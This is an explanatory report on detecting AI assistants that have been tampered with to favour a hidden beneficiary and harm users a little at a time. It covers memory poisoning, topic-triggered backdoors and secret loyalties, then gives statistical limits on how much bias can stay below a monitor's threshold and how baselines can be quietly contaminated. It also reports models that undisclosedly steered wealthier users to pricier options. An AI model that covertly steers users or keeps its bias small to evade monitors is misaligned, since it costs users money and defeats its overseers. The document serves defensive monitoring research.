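# Detecting compromised AI assistants that harm users slowly

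## What a compromised assistant is and how slow harm escapes notice

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that answers its users' questions and increasingly acts for them. It compares products, books travel, cancels subscriptions and suggests where to keep savings. Many assistants also have persistent memory, which consists of notes about the user that the assistant keeps and reads in later conversations. A compromised assistant is one that somebody has altered, without its users' knowledge, to serve another party's interests at the users' expense. That party, called the beneficiary, could be a seller, a criminal group, a foreign government, or the company that runs the assistant.

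A compromised assistant could do its damage all at once, by emptying an account or leaking a file. It could also use slow extraction, taking a little from each user over weeks or months through slightly worse recommendations and charges that nobody questions. This is hard to catch because each conversation may look fine to a reviewer who judges it alone (per-conversation review). There appears to be no published test of a monitor against exactly this threat, so the evidence comes from related problems, and some of it applies much better than the rest.

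### Tampered, faulty or misused

A compromised assistant has lost what information security calls integrity. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines this for AI systems as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their behaviour. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents that trade and pay, narrows the idea to whether something has compromised the agent's decision-making and pulled it away from its financial objectives. Neither definition concerns the quality of the advice, so an assistant can give bad advice and still have integrity.

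Assistants that nobody has tampered with can also behave badly in ways that look a lot like theft. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models identical requests on behalf of 32 synthetic users, with a fixed list of 200 options for each kind of purchase, so that only the users' personal data differed. Eight of the thirteen consistently picked more expensive options for wealthier users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the widest gaps, at $198 on a flight and $284 a month on health insurance. Even when asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, though the gap shrank to about $20 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8. The models seldom mentioned that they had passed over something cheaper. These were single exchanges with a mock catalogue, and a rich traveller who has not asked for the cheapest seat may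 well prefer the better one. An assistant's memory can also go wrong without an attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes assistants that mistake a passing request for a standing preference, after which later conversations drift away from what the user wants.

Overspending alone is weak evidence that an assistant is compromised. A compromised assistant should differ from a faulty one in where the money goes. A faulty assistant that overrates expensive things will send its users to many expensive sellers, while a compromised one should keep favouring the same beneficiary, even when that beneficiary's product is not the expensive one. This is an inference, not a finding, and the distinction is imperfect because a model can also pick up an innocent bias towards a well-known brand from its training data.

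Commercial influence makes it even harder to tell whether an assistant is compromised. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, point out that paid advertising, a platform's preference for its own products and steering by outsiders have similar observable effects but call for different remedies. An undisclosed commission that changes the advice makes an assistant compromised, but a clearly labelled advertisement does not, because the user knows about it.

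Misuse differs from compromise. When a person asks an uncompromised assistant to write scam emails, the user causes the harm and someone else is the victim. According to the OECD's summary, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks also lists misuse separately from supply-chain attacks and prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model reads).

### Where the tampering can sit

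Tampering can change the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that shape every reply to every user. It can also change the hidden instructions that an operator places before each conversation and that users normally never see. In persistent memory, one planted note keeps influencing later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found that companies have already tried this for promotion. Tampering can also affect the tools and retrieved documents that the assistant uses, such as a shopping search or a web page, which determine the options the model can compare.

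A compromised assistant can harm a user while very little of its work looks wrong. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes an invented office case in which an imported note instructs an agent to name a firm called Harbor Clearing in expense summaries. The note later disappears, but by then the agent has stored the instruction as a default rule. In a new session, the user asks for a routine summary. The agent writes a complete one, but names Harbor Clearing as the recipient instead of Northstar Travel. The summary would pass a check on whether the agent had finished its task. An agent's choice of tools can hide even more. Qiu and Mei observe that if an agent queries one booking site and not another, the comparison leaves out everything on the second site, and the user never sees the agent make that choice.

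*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) argues for examining the whole system, including its memory, tools and permissions. An untouched model can behave like a tampered one if its memory contains a rule that produces the same behavior, and testing a model in a plain chat window cannot establish how it will behave inside different software. The location of the compromise also determines how far the harm spreads. Altered weights affect every user of the model, while a note in the assistant's memory for one user affects only that user. A search for patterns shared across users will miss such a note unless it appears in many users' memories.

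### Backdoors and secret loyalties

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only under a certain condition, called the trigger. Matsuoka writes this as a rule with two branches. The trigger function *T(x, e, m, h)* depends on the current message *x*, the surroundings *e* (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), the memory *m* and the software *h* around the model. The system follows a malicious policy when *T* equals 1 and a benign one when *T* equals 0. The attacker wants the malicious branch to work reliably and the benign branch to look like any other assistant. The trigger can be a fixed phrase, a date, a topic, or a state that builds up over several turns of conversation.

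In the textbook case, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the behaviour in advance. With a secret loyalty, the model decides more for itself. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. In the full form of secret loyalty, the model works out in each situation whether it has an opening to serve that actor and how to do so. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes the extreme case, a model that pursues its hidden goal all the time and needs no password.

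In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) place the two on one spectrum and study a case in between. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme acts that would favour one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views pointing that way. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations that should have triggered it, and in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the condition. Even a narrow loyalty is harder to install than an ordinary fixed-trigger backdoor, which worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples when trained under matched conditions.

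Banerjee and Aarne judged in 2026 that models could not yet scheme on an attacker's behalf across diverse situations, but might soon be able to. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* raises the possibility that a trained-in loyalty might generalize in ways the attacker did not intend, which would make it less reliable and perhaps easier to notice.

Slow extraction could work with something less ambitious, though, such as the rule "when two options are close, prefer the partner." This rule has no password that a tester could discover by chance. It also differs from the broad ideological bias that Banerjee and Aarne consider easy to detect. Evaluators can expose a political slant by asking about politics repeatedly, but to expose this rule they would have to guess which bank or detergent to ask about.

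### Six months with an invented user

In this invented example, Carol Dietz runs a school office and uses an AI assistant at home for shopping, subscriptions and savings. She has 240 conversations with it between January and June. Someone has altered the assistant to favour a referral network's partners when options are nearly equal. The network earns commissions from these partners, which are certain shops, a phone company, an app maker and a bank. The assistant behaves exactly as an honest one would in 228 of the conversations, and the other twelve cost her a total of $221.

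| When | What the assistant advised | Reason it gave | Cost to Carol by the end of June |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Keep $12,000 in an account paying 3.4% a year, when an equally safe one paid 4.2% | Better app, quicker transfers | $48 |
| January | Buy a vacuum cleaner at $189 when a comparable one cost $164 | Longer warranty | $25 |
| Every month | Reorder household supplies from a shop that charged $4 more per order | Delivery on the day she prefers | $24 |
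| February | Keep a meal-planning app after its free trial, at $9 a month from March | She had opened it several times that week | $36 |
| April | Take a phone plan at $6 a month more than one that covered her use | Room for a busy month | $18 |
| May | Book a flight $31 dearer than a similar one | Shorter layover | $31 |
| June | Buy an extended warranty for the washing machine, duplicating cover she already had | Repairs can cost over $200 | $39 |
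| **Total** | | | **$221** |

That is $8.50 a week. The largest item never appears on a bill at all, because it is interest she did not receive.

Each loss is the difference between Carol's position and the position she would be in if an honest assistant had advised her on the same facts. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence through the same kind of comparison, P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c). This is the probability that user *u*, in context *c*, is recommended product *x* with an intervention π, minus the probability without one. Someone inventing a case can fill in the second term, but neither Carol nor a reviewer reading her conversations can, because the honest reply was never written.

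The flight in May was easy to justify, because the layover really was shorter and Carol had once complained about long waits. The extra $31 is well below most of the flight price gaps that Priyanshu and colleagues measured in untampered models. To object, a reviewer would need that day's fares and an opinion about what an hour of Carol's time is worth. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) studies this sort of steering, in which an outsider publishes content that nudges an agent toward one of several plausible options, none of which clearly conflicts with the user's core requirements. The outsider knows nothing about the user, but the agent uses the user's own data to give personal reasons for choosing the outsider's product. The user then approves the choice, so the record shows her consent.

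If 100,000 users like Carol each lost $221 in half a year, the total would be $22.1 million, although the beneficiary would receive only part of that as commission. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main threats because the payoff is small for the skill required. Their judgement also rests on the difficulty of corrupting a frontier model, and planting a memory or rigging a shopping tool should be far easier. Their reasoning seems strong for an outside gang that must get at the weights, but weak for a company that already stands between the assistant and the sale.

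### What a monitor can watch, and what it can catch

A monitor can look at one conversation, at one user's history, or at all users together. Carol's May conversation contains a defensible flight recommendation. Her history contains twelve choices that all favoured partners of one referral network, but this is visible only if someone checks who pays whom. The combined record of all users might show the assistant steering thousands of people with quite different needs to the same bank. Longitudinal monitoring follows measurements of the same user, account or assistant over time. Pooling combines evidence from many users to test for one shared pattern.

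Only the provider, the company that runs the assistant, could see all of this, and only if it keeps the logs and combines them. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that a user who reads one exchange at a time has little from which to detect months of drift, while the same drift is apparent in the developer's aggregate data. Lange is concerned with delusion and emotional dependency, not hidden commissions, but the argument also applies here. So does Lange's conclusion that a developer that could detect an accumulating harm and does not has failed its users, whether or not the harm was preventable. However, the provider may itself benefit from the harm, or may employ the person who tampered with the assistant.

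Carol can read her own conversations, and according to Microsoft, most assistants let her view and delete her saved memories. She also has her bank statements and other shops' prices, which the provider may not have. An employer has less complete evidence. Microsoft advises corporate security teams to search company email and chat for links that carry memory-planting instructions, but the search it describes goes back at most 30 days, so by March it would miss a link from January. Carol's employer would find nothing because she uses the assistant at home.

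Outside auditors start with the least access. Without the provider's help, they can open test accounts and question the assistant, but they cannot read real users' histories. Lange wants reviewers to have access to the developer's training data and monitoring systems, authority to publish what they find, and no commercial tie to the developer. Lange also concedes that to detect what users cannot, a developer must observe them more closely, which is a form of power over them.

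Catching the assistant can mean flagging a reply, a user's account or the model. Flagging the June reply would save Carol $39 and would probably pass for a routine correction of bad advice. If the tampering is in her assistant's memory, the useful flag is the one on her account, because deleting the planted note would end the tampering. If it is in the weights, deleting notes changes nothing, and somebody has to flag the model. The share of flags that are correct (precision) depends on how common tampering is among the replies, accounts or models being examined (prevalence). Investigators can flag a model without judging any particular reply. They could establish that an assistant favours one bank more than its users' needs explain, and withdraw it, without ever being able to tell Carol whether the flight in May was honest advice.

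## The statistics of rare tampering and small harms

Suppose a provider reviews a million conversations, and one in every 10,000 is harmful. Its reviewer, a person or a program, flags 80% of the harmful conversations and 1% of the harmless ones. The reviewer therefore correctly flags 80 of the 100 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 80 of the 10,079 flags are correct, so precision is about 0.8%.

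The general formula is an application of Bayes' rule. The share of all conversations that are both harmful and flagged is recall times prevalence. The share that are harmless and flagged is the false positive rate times one minus prevalence. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

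With the numbers above, the share of flags that are right is 0.00008 / (0.00008 + 0.009999), or about 0.8%. Better recall barely helps, since catching every harmful conversation would raise this to only about 1%. For half of the flags to be right, the reviewer could flag no more than about 1 in 12,500 harmless conversations.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even software that recognised every trace would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 100 false alarms a day, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. The break-in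 rate was an assumption, as is the 1 in 10,000 used here, because nobody seems to have measured how common compromised assistants are.

Detectors built for AI agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on one with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a hijacked run above a clean run about 88% of the time. With 2% of runs hijacked, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1% its precision would be 0.4%. Precision also depended on the harmless runs. At 2% prevalence, it was 11.7% when they were plainly benign and 3.9% when they were all hard cases, which a detector easily mistakes for attacks. A detector of slow extraction would face hard cases like these, since honest assistants often recommend the more expensive flight. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) found that the precision of LLM judges also collapsed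 at 5% prevalence.

Flags this unreliable can still be informative when counted across many conversations. Twelve of Carol's 240 conversations were harmful. The reviewer described above would flag about twelve of the 240, about ten of them correctly, but only two or three if her assistant were honest. If false flags fall at random, fewer than one in 100,000 users with an honest assistant would get twelve or more. A reviewer is unlikely to catch 80% of choices as defensible as Carol's flight, but the same logic works with much weaker evidence than a flag if there is enough of it.

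### Adding up weak evidence

Suppose an honest assistant recommends firm X 20% of the time for some kind of purchase, and a compromised one recommends it 30% of the time. The compromised assistant is then 1.5 times as likely as the honest one to recommend X (0.3 / 0.2), and 0.875 times as likely to recommend another firm (0.7 / 0.8). These numbers are likelihood ratios. They multiply across independent observations, so statisticians add their logarithms instead. Each recommendation of X adds 0.405 nats (natural-logarithm units) to the total, and each recommendation of another firm subtracts 0.134.

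If the assistant is compromised, the total rises on average by

D = 0.3 × 0.405 − 0.7 × 0.134 ≈ 0.028 nats per recommendation.

This average is the relative entropy, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, of the compromised behaviour from the honest behaviour. It is zero when the two are identical and grows roughly with the square of the difference between them. If the assistant is honest, the total drifts down at a similar pace.

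The sequential test in Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) adds up the log-likelihood ratios of successive observations until the total crosses an upper threshold, which means "compromised", or a lower one, which means "honest". If the upper threshold is ln(1/α), the chance of ever accusing an honest assistant is at most α, however long the test runs. A provider that instead repeated an ordinary significance test every week on the growing data would eventually accuse an honest assistant. Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with error rates as low as the sequential test's needs fewer observations on average.

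The expected length of the test follows almost at once. It needs ln(1/α) nats and receives D nats per observation, so it takes about

ln(1/α) / D observations.

For firm X and an α of 1%, that is 4.6 / 0.028, or about 160 recommendations.

Wald's test assumes that the assistant was either honest or compromised from the first observation. If somebody tampers with it later, the honest period counts in its favour. After a year of honest advice to 1,000 users, each receiving three recommendations a week, the total would stand near −4,000 nats, and a newly compromised assistant would need about eleven months just to bring it back to zero. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by never letting the total go negative:

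S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio of observation t)

The monitor raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. Statisticians have since applied charts of this kind to doctors' results. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, includes a simulated series whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation, far too little to see in a plot. The CUSUM caught the shift after 60 observations, which was lucky, since the theoretical average at that threshold is around 200. A lower threshold would have caught the shift sooner, but it would also have raised a false alarm long before the shift.

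The CUSUM's average delay is also about ln(1/α)/D, and no other method can do much better when false alarms must be rare. But α here is the rate of false alarms per observation, whereas in Wald's test it is the chance of ever making a false accusation. A CUSUM that runs long enough is therefore certain to raise some false alarms.

### From one user to a hundred thousand

A monitor will not usually know that firm X is the beneficiary. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate firms and the provider wants at most a 1% chance of falsely accusing any of them. The simplest method is to test each firm at α = 0.000001, which raises the evidence needed from 4.6 to 13.8 nats and the number of recommendations from about 160 to about 490. Searching 10,000 firms instead of testing one only triples the number of recommendations needed, because the evidence required grows with the logarithm of the number of firms.

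Carol might get three relevant recommendations a week. At that rate, collecting the 490 needed for the test would take about three years, and the provider will probably have replaced the model more than once by then. If 1,000 users all have assistants with the same bias, they get 3,000 recommendations a week between them, and pooling these shortens the test to about a day.

That assumes the provider knows which 1,000 users to pool. If they are hidden among 100,000 users, the overall rate for firm X rises only from 20% to 20.1%. Relative entropy falls about nine-thousandfold, while the number of recommendations per week grows only a hundredfold, so detection takes about 15 weeks. A smaller bias also makes detection harder. If the compromised assistants name X in 21% of recommendations instead of 30%, the provider needs about ninety times as many recommendations to detect it.

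| Whose recommendations the monitor tests | X named in 30% by compromised assistants | X named in 21% by compromised assistants |
|---|---|---|
| One affected user | 490 recommendations, about 3 years | 45,000 recommendations, about 290 years |
| 1,000 affected users, pooled | 490 recommendations, about a day | 45,000 recommendations, about 15 weeks |
| 1,000 affected users among 100,000 | 4.4 million recommendations, about 15 weeks | 440 million recommendations, about 28 years |

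These figures are averages. A test that needs 490 recommendations on average could easily finish after 300 or after 700. A provider that used a CUSUM instead and wanted only one false alarm a decade across all 10,000 firms would need about 830 recommendations in the pooled case, which would take two days instead of one.

Tampering is also easier to detect when it favors an obscure firm, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has reason to avoid one. Firm X started at 20%, and a ten-point increase is hard to distinguish from the normal variation in recommendations of a market leader. If the assistant used to name a firm once in a thousand recommendations and now names it about once in ten, the same ten-point increase would be detectable after about 40 recommendations, which is three months of Carol's history.

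A smaller bias can also do more total harm. The 30% bias gains the beneficiary an average of about 49 extra recommendations before an alarm, while the 21% bias gains about 450, because its weekly gain is ten times lower but lasts ninety times as long. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) analyses this trade-off for an adversary who knows γ, the average time that the monitor allows between false alarms. It models the monitored quantity as a random walk in continuous time, to which the adversary adds a steady drift. The total damage before detection is greatest when the drift is of the order of 1/√γ, and this maximum grows in proportion to √γ. A monitor that tolerates a hundredth as many false alarms would therefore let such an adversary do ten times the damage. At a drift of exactly 1/√γ, detection takes more than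 half as long as the typical wait for a false alarm, so an alarm would be very weak evidence of tampering.

The usual formula for detection time fails for an adversary this careful. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026), a companion paper on separate observations, shows that once D falls to about 1/γ, the delay becomes as long as γ, to within a constant factor. For firm X and one false alarm per million recommendations, this begins at a bias of roughly 0.06 percentage points, far below any in the table. The adversary also has to know γ. An employee of the provider might know it, but an outsider who plants notes in users' memories would have to guess.

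### What breaks the sums

The calculations so far assume that the monitor is given the exact honest rate and the size of the bias, and that its observations are independent. None of these assumptions would hold for a real assistant.

The closest test on real traffic comes from work on distributed model extraction, in which customers secretly copy a company's model by spreading their questions over many accounts that each look ordinary. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) added simulated extraction campaigns to WildChat, a public log of real chatbot conversations, and tried to detect them from the questions alone. A monitor for compromised assistants has to examine the assistant's answers instead, but it faces the same statistical difficulty of detecting a hidden purpose shared by many small, individually normal events.

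Correlated recommendations provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Carol's monthly order of household supplies is one decision repeated six times, so it should not count as six pieces of evidence. The effect is stronger across users, because a sale at firm X changes thousands of recommendations in the same week. If the correlation between recommendations within a week is only 0.01, 3,000 of them carry about as much information as 97 independent ones, and the pooled test takes five weeks instead of a day. Khilar had to allow for this when reporting false alarms. One detector raised none in 960 windows of traffic, but the windows came from only 24 separate weeks, so the result shows only that its false alarm rate is below about 12%. If the windows had been independent, the same result would have shown a rate below about 0.3%.

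This is awkward for a test that needs an α of one in a million, since no provider has a million independent weeks to check it against. Khilar's more cautious method ranks each new week against past ones without assuming a formula for normal variation. With 320 past windows, a single week can contribute at most about 2.2 nats, however blatant the campaign. At that rate, reaching the 13.8 nats needed to accuse one firm out of 10,000 would take at least seven weeks.

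A firm's recommendation rate can change without tampering. Firm X may cut its prices and deserve more recommendations, but a monitor with a fixed 20% baseline cannot distinguish an honest rise to 21% from a one-point bias. Pooling makes this worse, because with a larger sample a smaller innocent change can trigger an alarm. When 1,000 users are hidden among 100,000, the whole signal is a tenth of a percentage point, held for 15 weeks, and ordinary changes in retail would probably hide it. When Khilar set thresholds once, on early weeks, they triggered alarms in 12% of later clean weeks instead of the intended 1%. Model updates would cause more abrupt changes. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that after such a change the old calibration may have to be suspended and rebuilt, which leaves a gap in monitoring every time the provider releases a new version.

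Comparing affected users with unaffected ones over the same weeks would cancel most of the drift, since a price cut reaches both groups. This is impossible when the tampering is in the weights, because then every user is affected.

The log-likelihood ratio in the worked example compares 20% with 30%. If the true rate is 21%, a CUSUM built on that ratio drifts down by 0.02 nats per recommendation on average and will almost never raise an alarm except by chance. It drifts upward only if the true rate exceeds about 24.8%. Because the size of the bias is unknown, the monitor needs several tests tuned to different sizes, and the smallest of these limits how small a bias it can detect.

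Even a well-tuned score can leave most of the evidence unused. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the theory to the moment a language model starts making things up. In principle, a detector could notice within about 1.3 tokens (word fragments) at a false alarm rate of 1%. A trained detector caught fewer than a third of the cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens on those. Itkin traced much of the gap to the detector's score, which captured only about 22% of the relative entropy in the data. A similar loss would increase detection time from three years to about fourteen for one user, and from one day to about five for 1,000 users.

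A referral network can spread its gains over several partners so that none stands out alone. If five of the 10,000 firms are partners and the monitor doesn't know which, there are about 8 × 10^17 possible groups of five. The number of recommendations needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Testing every group would therefore take about 1,600 recommendations, a little over three times as many as testing single firms, provided the five partners' combined share rises from 20% to 30%. No computer could check that many groups one by one, so in practice the monitor would need a shortcut or a list of who pays whom.

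Pooling by firm does not help if each user's assistant serves a different beneficiary, as would happen if many unrelated shops planted notes in the assistants' memory. Each user would again face a three-year wait. The monitor could instead pool something the cases have in common, such as how much users overpaid, but overpayment alone would not distinguish compromised assistants from faulty ones.

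Finding the affected users is hard even when the beneficiary is shared. In Khilar's tests with 1,000 to 2,500 real account-weeks, no detector caught campaigns that made up 2.5% of accounts or less while keeping false alarms low, and the 1,000 affected users in the table make up only 1%. In a larger simulated population, the guilty accounts still stood out clearly when Khilar scored them as a group, but the detector could no longer work out which accounts belonged together. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method recovered nearly all of the rest, although it used a threshold and a campaign size that a real provider would not know. A provider that found a few planted notes by other means might be able to do something similar.

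If the assistant was compromised before anyone measured its normal behaviour, 30% is the baseline, the relative entropy is zero, and no amount of data will reveal a change. A beneficiary can get much the same result by starting small. Monitors that cope with honest drift do so by updating their baseline, and a slow enough increase becomes part of it. Khilar simulated campaigns that grew gradually through the weeks used for calibration. On weeks not used to design the monitor, the most robust detector went from catching 98% of campaigns to 32%, and another went from 89% to none. The thresholds came from the top 1% of past scores, so the attacker controlled them once contaminated windows made up more than 1% of the history.

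Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of old baselines next to the updated ones. This seems right for an assistant but incomplete, because the frozen copy becomes outdated as prices and products change, and it is useless if the assistant was already compromised at launch. In that case, the assistant has to be compared with something external, such as other companies' assistants given the same requests.

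### When honest behaviour looks the same

Even with clean data, a good baseline and plenty of time, the monitor can fail if honest assistants sometimes behave just as a compromised one would. Let π be the probability that a given week includes a group of ordinary users whose questions have the same joint probability distribution as the campaign's and are independent of everything else that week. Then any test with a false alarm rate of at most α detects the campaign with probability at most α/π. Khilar calls this result law matching.

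A week with the campaign is statistically identical to a clean week in which the innocent group appears. The alarm goes off in a clean week with probability at most α, and the innocent group appears in a fraction π of clean weeks. Even if every false alarm fell in those weeks, the alarm rate in them would be at most α/π, so the same limit applies to weeks with the campaign.

For assistants, the innocent group corresponds to an innocent bias, such as a preference for a well-known brand picked up in training. If one in ten honest releases had a preference of the same form and strength as the tampering, a test that wrongly flags 1% of honest releases could catch at most 10% of tampered ones. If half of honest releases had one, the test could catch at most 2%. Data from more users or more months would not raise these limits. They rest on the strong assumption that the innocent bias matches the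 tampering exactly, but tests by Priyanshu and colleagues showed that innocent biases are common.

The obvious way to tell tampering from an innocent preference for a bank is to check whether the assistant's recommendations change with the bank's commission agreements. If a referral network drops the bank and signs up another, and the recommendations switch in the same month, training data is a poor explanation. This test only works if the assistant somehow receives an up-to-date list of partners, because a preference fixed in the weights would not change. It also requires someone to see the contracts, which conversation logs do not contain.

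Khilar points out that Wald's formula applies again, with weeks as the observations, whenever honest and compromised behaviour differ even slightly. Imitating honest behaviour more closely shrinks D, so the campaign takes longer to detect but remains detectable.

### How much can be taken unnoticed

Khilar also derives the campaign that is hardest to detect. Suppose ordinary users send questions of a certain useful kind a share *p* of the time, and the attacker wants a larger share *c*. The attacker's best disguise is to draw useful questions exactly as ordinary users would, and the rest likewise, changing only the proportions. The relative entropy per question is then

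d(c‖p) = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)),

and nothing else about the questions gives the attacker away.

A compromised assistant might follow the rule "when two options are close, prefer the partner." It would then recommend the partner to the sort of user who might have received that advice anyway, at the usual price and with the usual reasons. The tampering would change only how often the assistant makes that recommendation.

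When *c* is close to *p*, the formula leads to a square-root law. Over *n* questions, an attacker who wants to stay below the detection threshold can add only about

√(2p(1 − p) n ln(1/α))

useful ones to the *pn* that honest users would have sent. In Khilar's data *p* was 1.48%. Over twelve weeks at 1,640 questions a week, with an α of 1%, this allows about 51 extra questions on top of roughly 290.

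The square root arises because the number of honest recommendations of firm X varies by chance from year to year, by an amount that grows with √n. A surplus of about that size can therefore go undetected. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) describes the same law for secret radio transmissions and messages hidden in images, and attributes the similarity to the mathematics of hypothesis testing.

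With *p* at 20% and α at one in a million, the law allows about 830 extra recommendations of firm X a year among 1,000 pooled users, who receive 156,000 recommendations in total. Among 100,000 users it allows about 8,300. The total grows only tenfold when the number of users grows a hundredfold, so the safe number per user falls from 0.8 a year to less than 0.1. Carol lost about $18 in each of her twelve harmful conversations. At $18 each, 8,300 extra recommendations would cost all 100,000 users together about $150,000 a year, compared with $44 million if every one of them lost money at Carol's rate.

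So a provider that pools its data well could, in principle, force a beneficiary to give up more than 99% of its gains or be caught. The beneficiary could avoid some of this by concentrating on a few accounts instead of biasing all of them. A planted note can make one user's assistant recommend X every time, which makes the account look like a loyal customer's. Khilar gives a square-root limit for this case as well. If 0.25% of 100,000 accounts really belong to loyal customers, only about 14 impostors could go undetected for twelve weeks at an α of 1%. The limit is low because such customers are rare, and more impostors could go undetected if X were a popular brand with many loyal customers.

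Both limits depend on knowing the honest rate exactly, because more data averages out chance variation but does not correct an error in that rate. If the provider knows only that an honest assistant would name firm X in 20% to 21% of recommendations, the beneficiary can safely take that whole extra percentage point indefinitely, and the safe gain grows in proportion to the number of users instead of its square root. Among 100,000 users, the extra point would be 156,000 recommendations a year, worth nearly $3 million at Carol's average loss.

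## Experiments in reviewing one conversation at a time

The last section used invented rates for its reviewer, which caught 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones. A real reviewer would usually be an LLM judge, a language model that reads and classifies another model's output, because no provider could pay people to read every conversation. *Unknown Unknowns*, by Devansh Srivastav, David Pape and Lea Schönherr of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, tests such judges on an unusually wide range of types of covert influence.

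### Ten behaviours in plain view

Srivastav and colleagues use the term "hidden intention" for a covert agenda in a model's output that can steer what users believe or do. They list ten categories: strategic vagueness, false claims of authority, needless refusals on safety grounds, invented consensus, insecure code, covert product promotion, political slant, flattering agreement with the user's beliefs, emotional pressure, and disinformation.

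The researchers first looked for these behaviours in publicly available models. For each category, they gave five prompts to three models, and every model showed the behaviour at least once. One small model, asked to choose between two makes of car, used the phrase "Cheapskate Chevrolet". The researchers chose prompts likely to bring out the behaviour, so the results can't be used to estimate how common it is.

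To test the judges, the experiments needed replies that could be labelled with certainty. They used two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, with their weights unchanged, and added software that checks the topic of each question. On one topic the software makes the model misbehave, and on all others the model answers normally. For product promotion, one version always recommends Mercedes when the question is about cars, and another always recommends Lenovo when it is about laptops. In effect, each version has a backdoor triggered by a topic. The experiments used 400 prompts per category, 4,000 in all, and about half triggered the misbehaviour.

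The label on each reply records whether the software triggered the behaviour. Three AI security researchers, two of whom co-wrote the study, checked 40 replies per category without seeing the labels. Their majority verdict matched the label in 87.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the category (95% for product promotion).

### Not knowing what to look for

Some judges received a description of the one behaviour to look for, some received all ten definitions, and some received only a general instruction to look for manipulation. The table gives averages over the ten categories.

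| Judge | Told which behaviour | Given all ten definitions | Told nothing specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | missed 12%, wrongly flagged 10% | missed 9%, wrongly flagged 29% | missed 20%, wrongly flagged 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | missed 18%, wrongly flagged 11% | missed 18%, wrongly flagged 21% | missed 27%, wrongly flagged 10% |
| o3 | missed 22%, wrongly flagged 10% | missed 33%, wrongly flagged 13% | missed 52%, wrongly flagged 3% |
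| Claude Opus 4 | missed 7%, wrongly flagged 15% | not tested | missed 2%, wrongly flagged 66% |

Without a description, o3 missed more than half of the manipulative replies, while Claude Opus 4 flagged two thirds of the innocent ones. The averages also hide worse results for strategically vague replies. GPT-5.4 missed 99.5% of these without a description, and o3 missed all of them, presumably because vagueness looks like an AI assistant's ordinary caution.

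Giving the judges all ten definitions helped only partly. GPT-5.4 and o3 missed fewer manipulative replies than they had with no description, but both raised more false alarms. On the study's combined measure of the two errors, every judge did worse than when it was given a description of the exact behaviour. An auditor who writes a long list of possible abuses should therefore expect more false alarms.

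Product promotion, the category closest to slow extraction, follows a different pattern. GPT-5.4 missed 51% of the promotions when told to look for them, but only 13.5% when not told. Telling it also lowered its false alarm rate, from 26.5% to 17.5%. All the other judges shifted in the same direction. Srivastav and colleagues do not explain this. The description may have raised the judges' threshold for flagging a reply, so that they passed one that praised Mercedes for plausible reasons. If so, warning a judge about hidden commissions could make it less likely to flag the sort of advice Carol received.

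### Too many false alarms

If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, GPT-5.4's rates with no description of the harmful behaviour (73% recall and a 10% false positive rate) give a precision of about 0.7%, or 137 false alarms for every correct flag. o3 would reach 1.6% but would miss half the harmful conversations. Even with a description of the behaviour, GPT-5.4's precision would still be about 0.7%.

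All four of these judges are older than the best models of late 2026, and newer models do better on some material. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* includes a test of Claude Sonnet 5.5, which read the actions of AI agents and judged whether each one served a goal that the user had not set. On one benchmark, it flagged 88% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of harmless ones. On another, where the harmless runs included deliberately confusing cases, it flagged 87% of hijacked runs and 31% of harmless ones. If 0.1% of runs were hijacked, precision would be about 2.3% on the first benchmark and 0.3% on the second.

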